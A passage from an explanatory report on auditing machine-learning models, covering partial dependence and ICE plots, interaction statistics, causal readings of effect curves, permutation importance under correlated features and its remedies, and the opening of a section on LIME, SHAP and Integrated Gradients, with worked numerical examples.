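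The case is therefore stronger evidence for readable models than for partial dependence plots. A partial dependence plot of one of the neural networks might well have shown the same drop for asthma, but it would have averaged over patients, which can hide details of a model's behaviour that an additive model's curves cannot hide.

### Jumps, gaps and plateaus

The same model was affected by the kind of data-coding error described at the start of this report. Most patients had a value of 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. The records used 0 whenever nobody had run the test or staff had assumed a normal result. The curve showed reduced risk at 0, probably for the same reason as in the earlier blood-oxygen example.

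The heart-rate curve was stranger, with high risk below 30 beats per minute and above 125, but a completely flat line between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues checked the data and found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered 0, which was the value for 91% of patients. If another hospital entered a true rate of 80, the model would have to make a prediction without any examples in that range.

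A plateau can be harder to interpret. Predicted risk rose steeply with age from about 66 but levelled off at about 85, although one might expect it to keep rising. Caruana and colleagues suggest that treatment may work equally well at all ages above 85, that other illnesses may be more likely to kill people that old, or that the model may have failed to learn a real increase. The curve also jumped at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance and activity, and again at 86, where the data were thinner and the jump may be an artefact. The fall above 100 was probably noise, because so few patients were that old.

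These examples suggest drawing a histogram under the curve to show where the data run out, and including in the grid any value that might be a code for missing data. Molnar and colleagues advise against evenly spaced grid values, which can fall in the empty stretch between ordinary values and outliers. They prefer quantiles or values sampled from the data.

A plot's scale can also hide an effect. Caruana and colleagues trained another model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave newborns a lower risk than older infants, and this difference was larger than the increase in risk it gave the very old. On an axis from 0 to 100 years, the dip for newborns is almost invisible, so the researchers drew a second plot of the first two years of life.

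### An effect that averages to zero

An effect can disappear completely from an averaged curve. Suppose the true outcome is y = x1 × x2 and the model f has learned this function perfectly. x1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and x2 is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of x1. x1 could be the dose of a drug, measured relative to its average, and x2 could mark a gene variant that reverses the drug's effect.

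To find the partial dependence of x1 at a value v, we set x1 to v for everyone. Half the predictions are then v and the other half are −v, so the average is 0 whatever v is, and the plot is flat. The ALE plot is flat too. Moving x1 across a bin of width w changes the prediction by +w for half the examples and by −w for the others, so the average difference is 0. (In a finite sample, both curves would wobble slightly by chance.)

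The ICE curves look completely different. Half have a slope of +1, and half have a slope of −1.

Permutation importance also detects the effect. The model's error is 0 before shuffling x1. Afterwards, each example has another example's value, x1′, and the squared error is (x1x2 − x1′x2)². This equals (x1 − x1′)² because x2² is always 1. Its average is the variance of x1 plus the variance of x1′, so the importance is 2.

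If x1 has a flat partial dependence plot but a clearly non-zero permutation importance, the auditor can conclude that x1 interacts with another feature, meaning that its effect on the prediction depends on that other feature's value. In an additive model, a flat curve would mean that the predictions did not depend on x1, so shuffling x1 would not change them.

Partial cancellation is easier to miss. If x2 is +1 for 60% of examples and −1 for the rest, the partial dependence plot has a slope of 0.2, which looks like a weak positive effect. But no example has a slope near 0.2, and the effect is strongly negative for 40% of them.

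Goldstein and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in both simulated and real data. In their simulation, the outcome rose by 5 for each unit increase in one feature when a second feature was zero or positive, and fell by 5 when the second was negative. For boosted trees trained on 1,000 examples, the partial dependence plot was almost flat, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

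The real data came from a clinical trial of two depression treatments, cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine, with 156 patients. Partial dependence showed no difference between the treatments. But for individual patients, switching from therapy to the drug changed the predicted depression score by anywhere from −3 to +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

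*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) calls this problem aggregation bias. More data or a finer grid won't solve it. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, show that if a model is suitably split into separate effects and interactions, a feature's partial dependence equals a constant plus that feature's separate effect. The partial dependence therefore carries no information about the interactions.

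### Looking for hidden interactions

Plotting the ICE curves under the average is the simplest remedy, but the curves often start at very different heights, which hides differences in their slopes. Centred ICE plots solve this by subtracting from each curve its value at a reference point, usually the feature's minimum. All the curves then start at zero and spread apart only if the feature has different effects on different examples. In a model of house prices in the Boston area, Goldstein and colleagues used such a plot to show that older housing raised the predicted price in some districts and lowered it in others. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested why, since the rising curves mostly belonged to districts with larger homes.

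With thousands of examples the lines merge into a solid block, so it helps to draw only a random sample. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also warns that curves can diverge because of noise or overfitting. This hardly matters to an auditor asking what the model does, because the model will use the pattern in its predictions whether or not it is real. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the depression data to choose treatments.

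Goldstein and colleagues propose a visual test for that second purpose. They fit an additive model, generate 19 artificial data sets from it, retrain the original kind of model on each and draw the ICE plots. They hide the real plot among these 19. If there were no interaction, a viewer would pick out the real plot only one time in 20. The plot for the depression trial was easy to identify, but the one for a model of wine quality was not, so the evidence for an interaction there was much weaker.

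A model with hundreds of features has too many plots to inspect by eye. The H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, reduces each pair of features to one number. It uses a two-feature partial dependence, PD12, which sets both features to chosen values for every example. If the features don't interact, PD12 is the sum of the two separate curves, once all three have been centred at zero. The statistic measures how far this fails:

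H² = sum of (PD12 − PD1 − PD2)² / sum of PD12²

Both sums run over the examples. For the hospital model, H² is 0. In the cancellation example, PD1 and PD2 are zero everywhere and PD12 is x1 × x2, so H² is 1.

Checking pairs can still miss an interaction among three features. Suppose f = x1 × x2 × x3, and each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Every two-feature partial dependence is then zero, because the third feature averages to zero. ICE curves would detect this interaction, as would a version of the statistic that compares one feature with all the others together.

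A high H-statistic indicates that features interact but not how. Regional plots make the interaction easier to see by dividing the examples into groups with similar curves and drawing one average curve for each group. Methods such as REPID and GADGET choose the groups with a decision tree that splits on the other features. In the cancellation example, a single split on x2 would produce two straight lines with slopes of +1 and −1.

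The splits can be misleading. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that if a feature interacts with one of two correlated features, the method may split on either. For example, a plot that separates married from unmarried patients might really reflect a difference between older and younger ones.

Regional plots also work less well when an effect changes gradually. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts electricity use from the hour, the temperature and whether it is a weekend. Two regions are enough to show how the effect of the hour differs between weekdays and weekends, but a small number of regions cannot properly describe an effect that shifts with every degree of temperature.

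Their alternative uses the differences within each bin of an ALE plot before they are averaged. Take the model f = x1³ + x2 + 0.5x1x2. Its slope with respect to x1 is 3x1² + 0.5x2. Among examples with the same x1, the slope varies only with x2, so plotting the slopes against x2 gives a straight line that shows the interaction. The method fits such curves in each bin for every other feature, flags the features that seem to affect the slope, and plots the shape of the interaction. In simulations, it worked well for interactions between two features, but less well when features were strongly correlated or when three or more interacted.

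Liu and Hiabu suggest changing the model instead. Their model combines products of curves, with one curve per feature, and every curve stays above zero. The partial dependence of one product on a feature is that feature's curve multiplied by the average product of the other curves. That average can't be zero, so the feature's effect can't cancel out. The model subtracts some products from others to allow negative effects, and the plots show the added and subtracted products separately.

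### When a curve describes the world

Even an accurate picture of the model may not show what would happen if someone changed the feature in reality. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when it does. They noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as the back-door adjustment formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

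E[y | do(x = v)] = the average of E[y | x = v, c] over all examples

Here E stands for an expected value, and c for the other features. If the model is accurate, f(v, c) is close to E[y | x = v, c], and the right-hand side is the partial dependence of x. The formula gives the true causal effect when the other features meet the back-door condition, which has two parts:

- None of them is an effect of x, whether direct or indirect.
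- Together they block every back-door path between x and y. Roughly speaking, this means that they account for everything that influences both.

The drug example from the first section fails the first part, because the concentration in the blood is an effect of the dose. In a model with both features, the curve for the dose may be flat even though the dose matters. Leaked features can cause the same problem. If salt raises blood pressure and a model includes the use of hypertension drugs as a feature, that use is partly an effect of salt, and holding it fixed hides some of salt's harm.

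Zhao and Hastie illustrate the point with the Boston housing data. In the raw data, homes further from the city's employment centres cost more. In the ICE curves of a random forest, greater distance lowers the predicted price, mainly very close to the centres. Both results can be correct, because location affects other features, such as crime, which the curves hold fixed and the raw comparison does not. The curves suggest that buyers will pay more to live near the centres if everything else is equal.

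Zhao and Hastie consider the back-door condition more plausible for air pollution, since pollution is unlikely to cause the other features in the data. The curves suggest that prices hardly change until pollution is high, and then drop. They still don't claim this drop is causal, because an unmeasured common cause could explain it. They recommend using the plots to form hypotheses, then testing those with an experiment or a carefully designed study.

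The model also has to be accurate for its plot to show the real relationship. Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which the outcome depended on the square of one feature. A linear regression gave a straight line and an overfitted random forest gave a ragged curve, while a support vector machine, another flexible kind of model, came closest to the true relationship. Each plot correctly described its model. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, define the true curve as the one that the process behind the data would produce. A plotted curve can differ from it because of the model's systematic errors, chance differences between training runs, or the particular examples used for averaging.

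Caruana and colleagues add that even the readable curves of their additive model are not causal. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves for correlated features.

The asthma case shows that meeting all these conditions may not be enough. Under the hospitals' policy, asthma led to intensive care, which prevented deaths. Among patients who already had pneumonia, asthma may therefore have caused a lower risk of dying. But doctors deciding whether to admit someone need to know that person's risk without intensive care, and the records contained few asthmatics who had not received it.

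Whether the curve reveals a fault therefore depends on how people will use the predictions. A health authority that only wanted to forecast the number of deaths could keep the asthma pattern as long as hospitals kept their policy. A hospital that used the same model to decide whom to admit would change the policy that produced the pattern.

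## When features are correlated: impossible data points and the remedies

Permutation importance and partial dependence both run the model on made-up examples. If the features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Nobody can have tested the model on such cases, because they don't exist, yet its predictions for them count as much towards the score as any others.

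### How impossible cases affect the score

Extrapolation means predicting for combinations of feature values that the training data do not contain. Suppose x1 and x2 each follow a bell curve with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. The gap x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it exceeds 0.95 in either direction for fewer than 3 examples in 1,000. Shuffling x1 raises the standard deviation to 1.41, and the gap then exceeds 0.95 for about half of the examples.

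Testing on held-out data doesn't show what a model will predict for these examples. In the extreme case, x1 and x2 are identical and y is their sum. The models x1 + x2, 2x1 and 2x2 then make the same perfect predictions for every real example, but shuffling x1 raises their errors by 2, 8 and 0. x1's importance score therefore depends on which of these models the training method happened to produce.

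Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the effect on data from a formula they had chosen themselves. (A later version, with Siyu Zhou as third author, appeared in 2021 as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.) The formula was:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + a little noise

All ten features were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients give the correct ranking, with x1 to x5 tied below x9 and x10. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples per simulation and averaged the permutation rankings over repeated simulations. When the features were independent, the rankings were correct for all three kinds of model. The researchers then gave x1 and x2 a correlation of 0.9 without changing the formula. In the rankings for the forests and networks, this pair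 rose above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9, although x9 has a larger coefficient. The ranking for the linear models stayed correct.

In another round, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so these two features should have ranked below x3, x4 and x5. In small data sets, even a weak correlation pushed them above the other three. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

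A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. Here y depended only on x1, and x2 was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. A decision tree divides the feature space into boxes and predicts the average y of the training examples in each box. Nearly all the examples lay along the diagonal, where x1 and x2 are similar, so the corner with high x1 and low x2 was empty. A box that covers this corner must stretch to the diagonal to contain any examples. In some trees it reaches examples where both features are high, and in others it reaches examples where both are low. The forest averages these trees, so its prediction in the corner depends partly on x2. Shuffling x2 moves many examples into the empty corners and changes their predictions, which gives this irrelevant feature a positive score.

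Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks on data like this, and the networks' predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. This variation also adds to the error after shuffling, and it distorts effect plots. The ICE curves were close to the true line where there was data, but could be far from it elsewhere.

### Why a linear model escapes

Suppose a linear model gives feature xj the coefficient b, and its error on some example is e = y − f(x). Shuffling replaces xj with another example's value, xj′, so the error becomes e + b(xj − xj′). Its square is:

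e² + 2be(xj − xj′) + b²(xj − xj′)²

The first term was there before shuffling. The middle term averages to zero on the training data because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature. The average of (xj − xj′)² is twice the variance of xj, so the importance is 2b² × Var(xj). This formula has no term for the correlation between xj and other features.

The linear model still extrapolates after shuffling, but a unit change in xj changes its prediction by the coefficient b everywhere, so the impossible examples give the same result as the possible ones. That result was correct in the simulation because the true formula was linear.

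Adding interaction terms is enough to remove this protection. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to the Boston housing data, and it predicted well on test data, with an R² of about 0.92. Yet shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error by about 220. Always predicting the average price would give a squared error of only about 84.

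### Replacing values with plausible ones

Conditional importance uses only plausible replacement values. For pregnancy, this could mean shuffling the column only among women. Continuous features are harder, because few examples share exactly the same values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, solved this by using the splits that the trees had already made:

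1. Choose which features to take into account, for example those whose correlation with xj is at least 0.2.
2. In each tree, find all the values at which the tree splits these features, and use them to divide the examples into cells.
3. Shuffle xj only among examples in the same cell.
4. Measure the loss of accuracy on examples that the tree did not train on, and average it over the trees.

In simulated data with 12 features, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another, the conditional scores followed the true coefficients more closely than ordinary permutation importance did. Correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored too high, but by much less than under the ordinary method.

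As *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* explains, the method needs large cells when it takes many features into account, because small ones would contain too few examples to shuffle. Large cells bring back some of the impossible combinations. The method is also slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, describe it as effective for data sets of up to about 500 examples but impractical for much larger ones. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, published a version that is generally faster and more stable, with an adjustable threshold that determines how closely the score resembles ordinary permutation importance.

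Conditional scores can be far lower than ordinary ones even when extrapolation does no harm. If y = x1 + x2 for the two features with correlation 0.95, and the model is f = x1 + x2, then the model is right everywhere, including for impossible combinations. Ordinary shuffling replaces x1 with a shuffled value x1′ and adds the average of (x1 − x1′)² to the error, which is 2. Conditional replacement draws x1′ from examples with the same x2, among which x1 has a variance of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The real value and its replacement are two independent draws from this distribution, so their average squared difference is 2 × 0.0975 = 0.195.

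The conditional score is less than a tenth of the ordinary one, even though the ordinary one had no extrapolation error. It is lower because it measures how much the model depends on the part of x1 that x2 cannot predict, and that part is small.

Borgonovo and colleagues avoid cells altogether. Their method shuffles only the unpredictable part of a feature:

1. Convert each feature's values to ranks, and convert the ranks to the matching points of a standard bell curve.
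2. Predict the converted xj from the other converted features. The residual is the actual value minus the predicted one.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the examples and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale, and run the model on them.

The example above needs no conversion, because its features already follow bell curves. If x2 is 2, the predicted x1 is 1.9, so a data point whose actual x1 is 2.1 has a residual of 0.2. If that residual is replaced with −0.3 from another data point, the new x1 is 1.6, which is still plausible with an x2 of 2. For other features, swapping residuals without the conversion could produce values outside the feature's range, such as a negative age. Ranks prevent this, because even the lowest rank corresponds to a value in the data.

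The method needs one extra regression for each feature but does not require retraining the model being audited. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new examples have the same distribution as the real ones if the features follow a Gaussian copula, which roughly means that correlations describe all the dependence between the converted features.

Points on a circle don't meet this condition. Each value of x2 goes with two values of x1, one positive and one negative, so the best prediction of x1 is always zero. The residual is therefore x1 itself, and the method becomes ordinary shuffling, which scatters points inside and outside the circle. The correlation between x1 and x2 is zero, so a table of correlations would not reveal the dependence. Molnar and colleagues recommend using at least one measure of dependence that detects non-linear relations.

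Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation to test their method. The method's scores nearly matched the correct conditional values for the linear models and neural networks, but varied more for the random forests. On the Boston data, the score for zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72, and highway access and the property-tax rate became the most important features.

That fall is weak evidence of extrapolation on its own, since conditional scores drop for correlated features even when a model is perfect. The predicted prices are better evidence, because ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme prices and the restricted method reduced it. A random forest trained on the same data showed little distortion, probably because a forest averages training prices and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

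Knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features, are another source of plausible values. They are made without using the answers, and designed so that swapping a feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced them in 2015 to limit false discoveries when researchers select features. To measure importance, an auditor replaces xj with its knockoff and records the rise in error. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a statistical test by Watson and Wright that does this for any kind of model.

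One set of knockoffs works for every feature, and the model needs no retraining. But making them requires an accurate description of how all the features vary together, which is rarely available. When Borgonovo and colleagues combined knockoffs with their conversion of the features to bell curves, zoning scored 54 in the Boston regression. Their two methods estimate the same quantity under ideal conditions, but here the results differed by a factor of 75. An auditor who reports a conditional score should therefore inspect some of the replacement values and say how they were made.

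### Training the model again

Refitting the model without a feature avoids made-up data points, because the original and refitted models make predictions only for real ones. In the example with y = x1 + x2, the best prediction without x1 is 1.95x2. It misses only the part of x1 that x2 cannot predict, so the error rises by 0.0975.

This is exactly half of the conditional score, because the refitted model only lacks the part of x1 that the other features can't predict, while conditional replacement also adds a random deviation in its place. Hooker and Mentch prove that, apart from small sampling effects, this factor of two holds for any least-squares linear model whose features are linearly related.

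Refitting requires training a new model for every feature. That may be acceptable for ten features, but Foote and Krizanc mention a prostate cancer data set with 12,600 genes. A variant shuffles a feature's column before retraining instead of deleting it. The original and retrained models then have the same number of features, which makes the statistical comparison fairer.

The more basic weakness for an audit is that the refitted model isn't the one being examined. Hooker and Mentch compared the two approaches on hourly bicycle rentals, using a forest with 14 features. Temperature ranked high in the forest's ordinary permutation scores, but quite low when they shuffled it and trained a new forest. The data also include how warm the air feels, so the new forest could probably use that instead. Both results can be right, because the original forest may well depend on temperature even if a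 new one could do without it.

Hooker and Mentch consider the most reliable approach to be removing or shuffling pairs of correlated features together and retraining the model. Group shuffling needs no retraining and, according to Molnar and colleagues, suits features that are strongly correlated within their group but not with features outside it. In the example, shuffling x1 and x2 as a pair raises the error by 7.8, and refitting the model without both raises it by 3.9, the whole variance of y. The conditional scores of the two features add up to only 0.39 and don't show that the pair determines y. Shuffling the pair also avoids impossible combinations of x1 and x2, but it can't show how much the model relies on each.

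### Importance from small steps

ALE plots limit extrapolation by moving each example only between the edges of its own bin. In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Jingyu Zhu and Daniel Apley turn these small steps into an importance score:

1. Record each example's change in prediction between the edges of its bin, as for an ALE plot.
2. Link these changes into paths. Each path takes one example from every bin, preferably examples with similar values of the other features.
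3. Add up the changes along each path, so that every path gives a curve.
4. Compute the variance of the curves' heights across all paths and examples.

The variance of the ordinary ALE curve gives a second score. If it is much lower than the score from the separate paths, the feature interacts with others. In the earlier example, where a gene variant reverses a drug's effect, the ordinary curve scores 0 and the separate paths score 1.

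For a linear model, the score is b² × Var(xj), half the ordinary permutation importance, and correlation between features doesn't change it. Both features in the model x1 + x2 score 1.

Zhu and Apley compared ALE scores with permutation importance on 100 neural networks. Each network was trained on a new sample of 200 examples with two nearly identical features that mattered about equally. Retraining a model can flip the ranking of such features, and extrapolation made this worse. Relative to their averages, the permutation scores varied two to four times as much between networks as the ALE scores did. The most uneven permutation scores for the two features were 0.20 and 0.93, compared with 0.20 and 0.38 for ALE.

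They also compared a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest that were about equally accurate on 10,000 examples. The ALE scores were similar for all three models, but the forest's built-in permutation score was more than ten times as high for one feature as for another that should have been equally important. Calculating ALE took two or three seconds per feature on a laptop, while 50 shuffles took between ten seconds and a minute.

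How the paths are formed matters for models with jagged predictions, such as forests. A simpler version links the smallest changes in each bin, then the next smallest, and so on, which makes random noise look like importance. In the forest, this version gave an irrelevant feature a score of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for paths through similar examples. Neither version uses the known answers, so the scores measure how much a feature changes the predictions, not whether it makes them more accurate.

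Borgonovo and colleagues' own ALE-based score did less well, giving values and rankings far from those they considered correct. Their formula squares the change within each bin before adding up the results. For a straight line, halving the bin width therefore cuts the score to a quarter, so the score depends heavily on the grid. Zhu and Apley avoid this problem by adding the changes together first.

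### Testing whether extrapolation is a problem

Since the remedies take extra work, it would help to know when ordinary shuffling is safe. Foote and Krizanc designed TRIP to test this for random forests. A forest bases each prediction on the training examples that fall into the same final groups, or leaves, as the new example. If those training examples are far away, the forest is extrapolating. The test has four steps:

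1. Before training, add a baseline column of random numbers that is independent of everything else.
2. Shuffle the feature of interest. For each example, compute the average distance to the training examples in its leaves.
3. Do the same after shuffling the baseline column instead, and average the difference between the two distances over all examples.
4. Swap the two distances at random within each example, and recompute the average difference. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of results more extreme than the original difference.

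A low p-value suggests that shuffling the feature moves examples unusually far from the data. In simulations, two features with a correlation of 0.75 had p-values of about 0.0001 to 0.0002, while typical p-values for independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the points on a circle. At a correlation of 0.25, the results were unclear, but permutation importance was only slightly inflated.

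TRIP works poorly when there are many features, because distances between examples then become too similar to compare. In simulations with 50 to 150 examples, the p-values of dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc suggest combining the features into a few summary variables first, but the scores then apply to those variables rather than to the original features.

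An auditor also can't apply the test exactly as designed to a finished model, because the baseline column has to be there during training. Foote and Krizanc judged the test by whether it flagged features whose ordinary scores were much higher than their conditional scores, but such a gap can appear without any extrapolation error, as the model x1 + x2 shows.

### A model that relies on a redundant feature

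The choice between ordinary and conditional scores matters most when a model relies on the wrong one of two correlated features. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how ill its patients are. A blood measurement, x2, gives the answer exactly, so y = x2. The other feature, x1, is the number of tests that doctors ordered. Doctors order more tests for sicker patients, so x1 has a correlation of 0.95 with x2. Both features again have variance 1 and an average of 0. A least-squares fit would use x2, but another training method might produce a model that uses x1, which predicts y almost as well. Suppose the resulting model is f = x1, which ignores the blood measurement.

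The model's error is the average of (x2 − x1)², which is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. After ordinary shuffling, x1 is unrelated to x2 and the error is 2, so the importance of x1 is 1.9. Conditional replacement preserves the relation between x1 and x2, so the error stays at 0.1 and the importance is 0. If the developers refit without x1, the new model has to use the blood measurement and its error falls to 0, so the score is −0.1.

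| Score for x1 | y = x1 + x2, model x1 + x2 | y = x2, model x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | 2 | 1.9 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.195 | 0 |
| Refitting without x1 | 0.0975 | −0.1 |
| ALE-based importance | 1 | 1 |

An auditor who used only conditional replacement would conclude that the number of tests didn't matter, although the model uses nothing else. At another hospital, where the number of tests is unrelated to illness, combinations that were impossible at the first hospital would be ordinary, and the model's error would be 2, the same as in the shuffled data.

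Defenders of conditional scores would reply that the zero is correct. The number of tests adds nothing for someone who has the blood measurement, and a researcher looking for useful predictors needs to know that. In an example from Strobl and colleagues, hospitals with more complications after surgery also have more deaths, because they treat sicker patients. The relation disappears among equally ill patients, so a high score for complications could mislead anyone trying to explain the deaths.

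They also object that ordinary shuffling breaks two relations at once, the one between xj and the answer and the one between xj and the other features, so a positive score may come from either. For a forest or a neural network, shuffling can mean measuring errors on impossible cases such as pregnant men, and an auditor could waste weeks on a fault that no real patient will trigger. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states the objection more formally. Unlike conditional replacement, ordinary shuffling needs the extra assumption that the shuffled combinations could occur in the data, because otherwise even a well-trained model may be unreliable on them.

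Zhu and Apley think underestimating a feature's importance is as serious as extrapolating. As the correlation between two important features approaches 1, both of their conditional scores approach 0, and a third feature with a tiny coefficient can outrank them. For example, in Borgonovo and colleagues' own figures for the ten-feature formula, the correct conditional score of x1 falls from 0.17 when x1 and x2 are independent to about 0.03 when their correlation is 0.9. That puts x1 below x7, whose coefficient is half as large. Zhu and Apley add that low scores are especially misleading if the correlation could break down in future, as at the second hospital.

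Much of the dispute is therefore about what people want to know. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the same choice for SHAP in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argue that neither approach is right in general. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) make the same point about the high scores that random forests give to correlated features, in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*. The scores are biased if someone reads them as coefficients, but they can be useful in genetics, where correlated markers may help to locate the variant that matters.

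### What to use for a fixed model

Ordinary shuffling is the better starting point for an audit of a fixed model. The auditor wants to know what this model depends on, and missing a complete reliance on a spurious feature is usually worse than investigating a harmless feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls the version of SHAP that ignores correlations the natural one for debugging.

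A high score still doesn't prove a fault. The model x1 + x2 scored 2, but it would remain perfect if the correlation between its features disappeared. The auditor also has to rule out extrapolation as the cause of the score, and can do a quick check by looking at the predictions for the shuffled examples. Impossible prices or stays of minus three days are a clear warning. ALE-based importance is a good second measure because it gave x1 a score of 1 in both examples without moving any case far from the data.

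Conditional replacement can also help if the auditor measures the change in the predictions instead of the change in the error. In the model that uses only the number of tests (x1), replacing that number with plausible values changes the predictions by a mean square of 0.195, while replacing the blood measurement doesn't change them at all. This identifies the feature the model uses, with hardly any extrapolation.

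In the limiting case, x1 and x2 are always equal. The only plausible replacement for a value is then the value itself, so conditional replacement changes nothing. To find out which feature the model uses, the auditor has to give it impossible examples in which the two differ.

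## Explaining single predictions with SHAP, LIME and gradients

An attribution method gives each feature a score for its part in one prediction, such as one patient's predicted risk. Auditors use these scores when a fault may affect only some predictions, or when the features are words or pixels and there are too many to plot one by one.

### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It imitates the model near one example with a linear model that a person can read. For a text, it works like this:

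1. Make thousands of altered versions of the text by deleting random words.
2. Run the original model on each version.
3. Give each version a weight, which is higher the more it resembles the full text.
4. Fit a linear model to the predictions, using only a few words, such as ten. Its inputs are 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is missing.
5. Read off the coefficients, which are the words' scores.

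The linear model g minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the altered versions z, where f is the model being explained. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the full text and σ is a width the user chooses. For images, LIME greys out patches of neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that classified newsgroup messages as about Christianity or atheism. The model was right on 94% of held-out messages. But the words LIME picked out for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the model then relied on the names of people who posted often.

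LIME's inventors point out two limits. It can assign importance only to the pieces it removes, so it can't explain a model that labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, which no single patch contains. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the example, no linear model will imitate it well. The user can check for the second problem by measuring how closely g matches f on the altered versions.

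### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the example's features one at a time. It credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed. This change can depend on the order, so a feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) takes this rule from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on sharing the winnings of a cooperative game.

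Let v(S) be the expected prediction when the model knows only the features in the set S. With p features in total, the score of feature j is:

φj = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Suppose a model predicts how many bicycles a workshop can finish by taking the smaller of its number of frames and its number of pairs of wheels. We compare a workshop that has one frame and three pairs of wheels, where the prediction is 1, with an empty workshop, where it is 0. If we reveal the frame first, the prediction stays at 0, and the wheels then raise it to 1. If we reveal the wheels first, the frame raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.5.

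In an additive model, the order makes no difference. The hospital model from earlier adds two days per illness and one day for an emergency, and its average prediction is 4.5 days. Patient F has three illnesses, compared with an average of 1.5, and was not an emergency admission, though half the patients were. The illness count scores 2 × (3 − 1.5) = 3 and the emergency column scores 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.5. These scores add up to 2.5 days, the difference between the average and this patient's prediction of 7.

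Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley's rule has three properties:

- The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.
- A feature that is missing from the example scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score doesn't fall.

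They considered a fourth property, symmetry, redundant. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play the same part. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a counterexample, so the proof needs symmetry too.

The exact formula soon becomes impractical, since 20 features already form more than a million sets. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, tries only a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, as LIME does. It weights the sets so that the linear model's coefficients equal Shapley's scores. With ten features, a set with one or nine known features gets 70 times the weight of a set with five. For tree models, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact scores quickly, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that these scores are exact only for one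 definition of v.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, the quickest score to compute is the gradient, the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature. Some users multiply it by the feature's value. But the slope can be close to zero for a feature that matters, as with the handwritten digits earlier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a prediction that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit, although the prediction would be 0 if x were 0.

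Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the example with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It computes the slopes at many points on the straight line from the baseline to the example, usually between 20 and 300, and averages them:

IGj = (xj − x′j) × the average slope of f with respect to xj along the line

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input's distance from the baseline, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the prediction. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction, provided the model is smooth enough.

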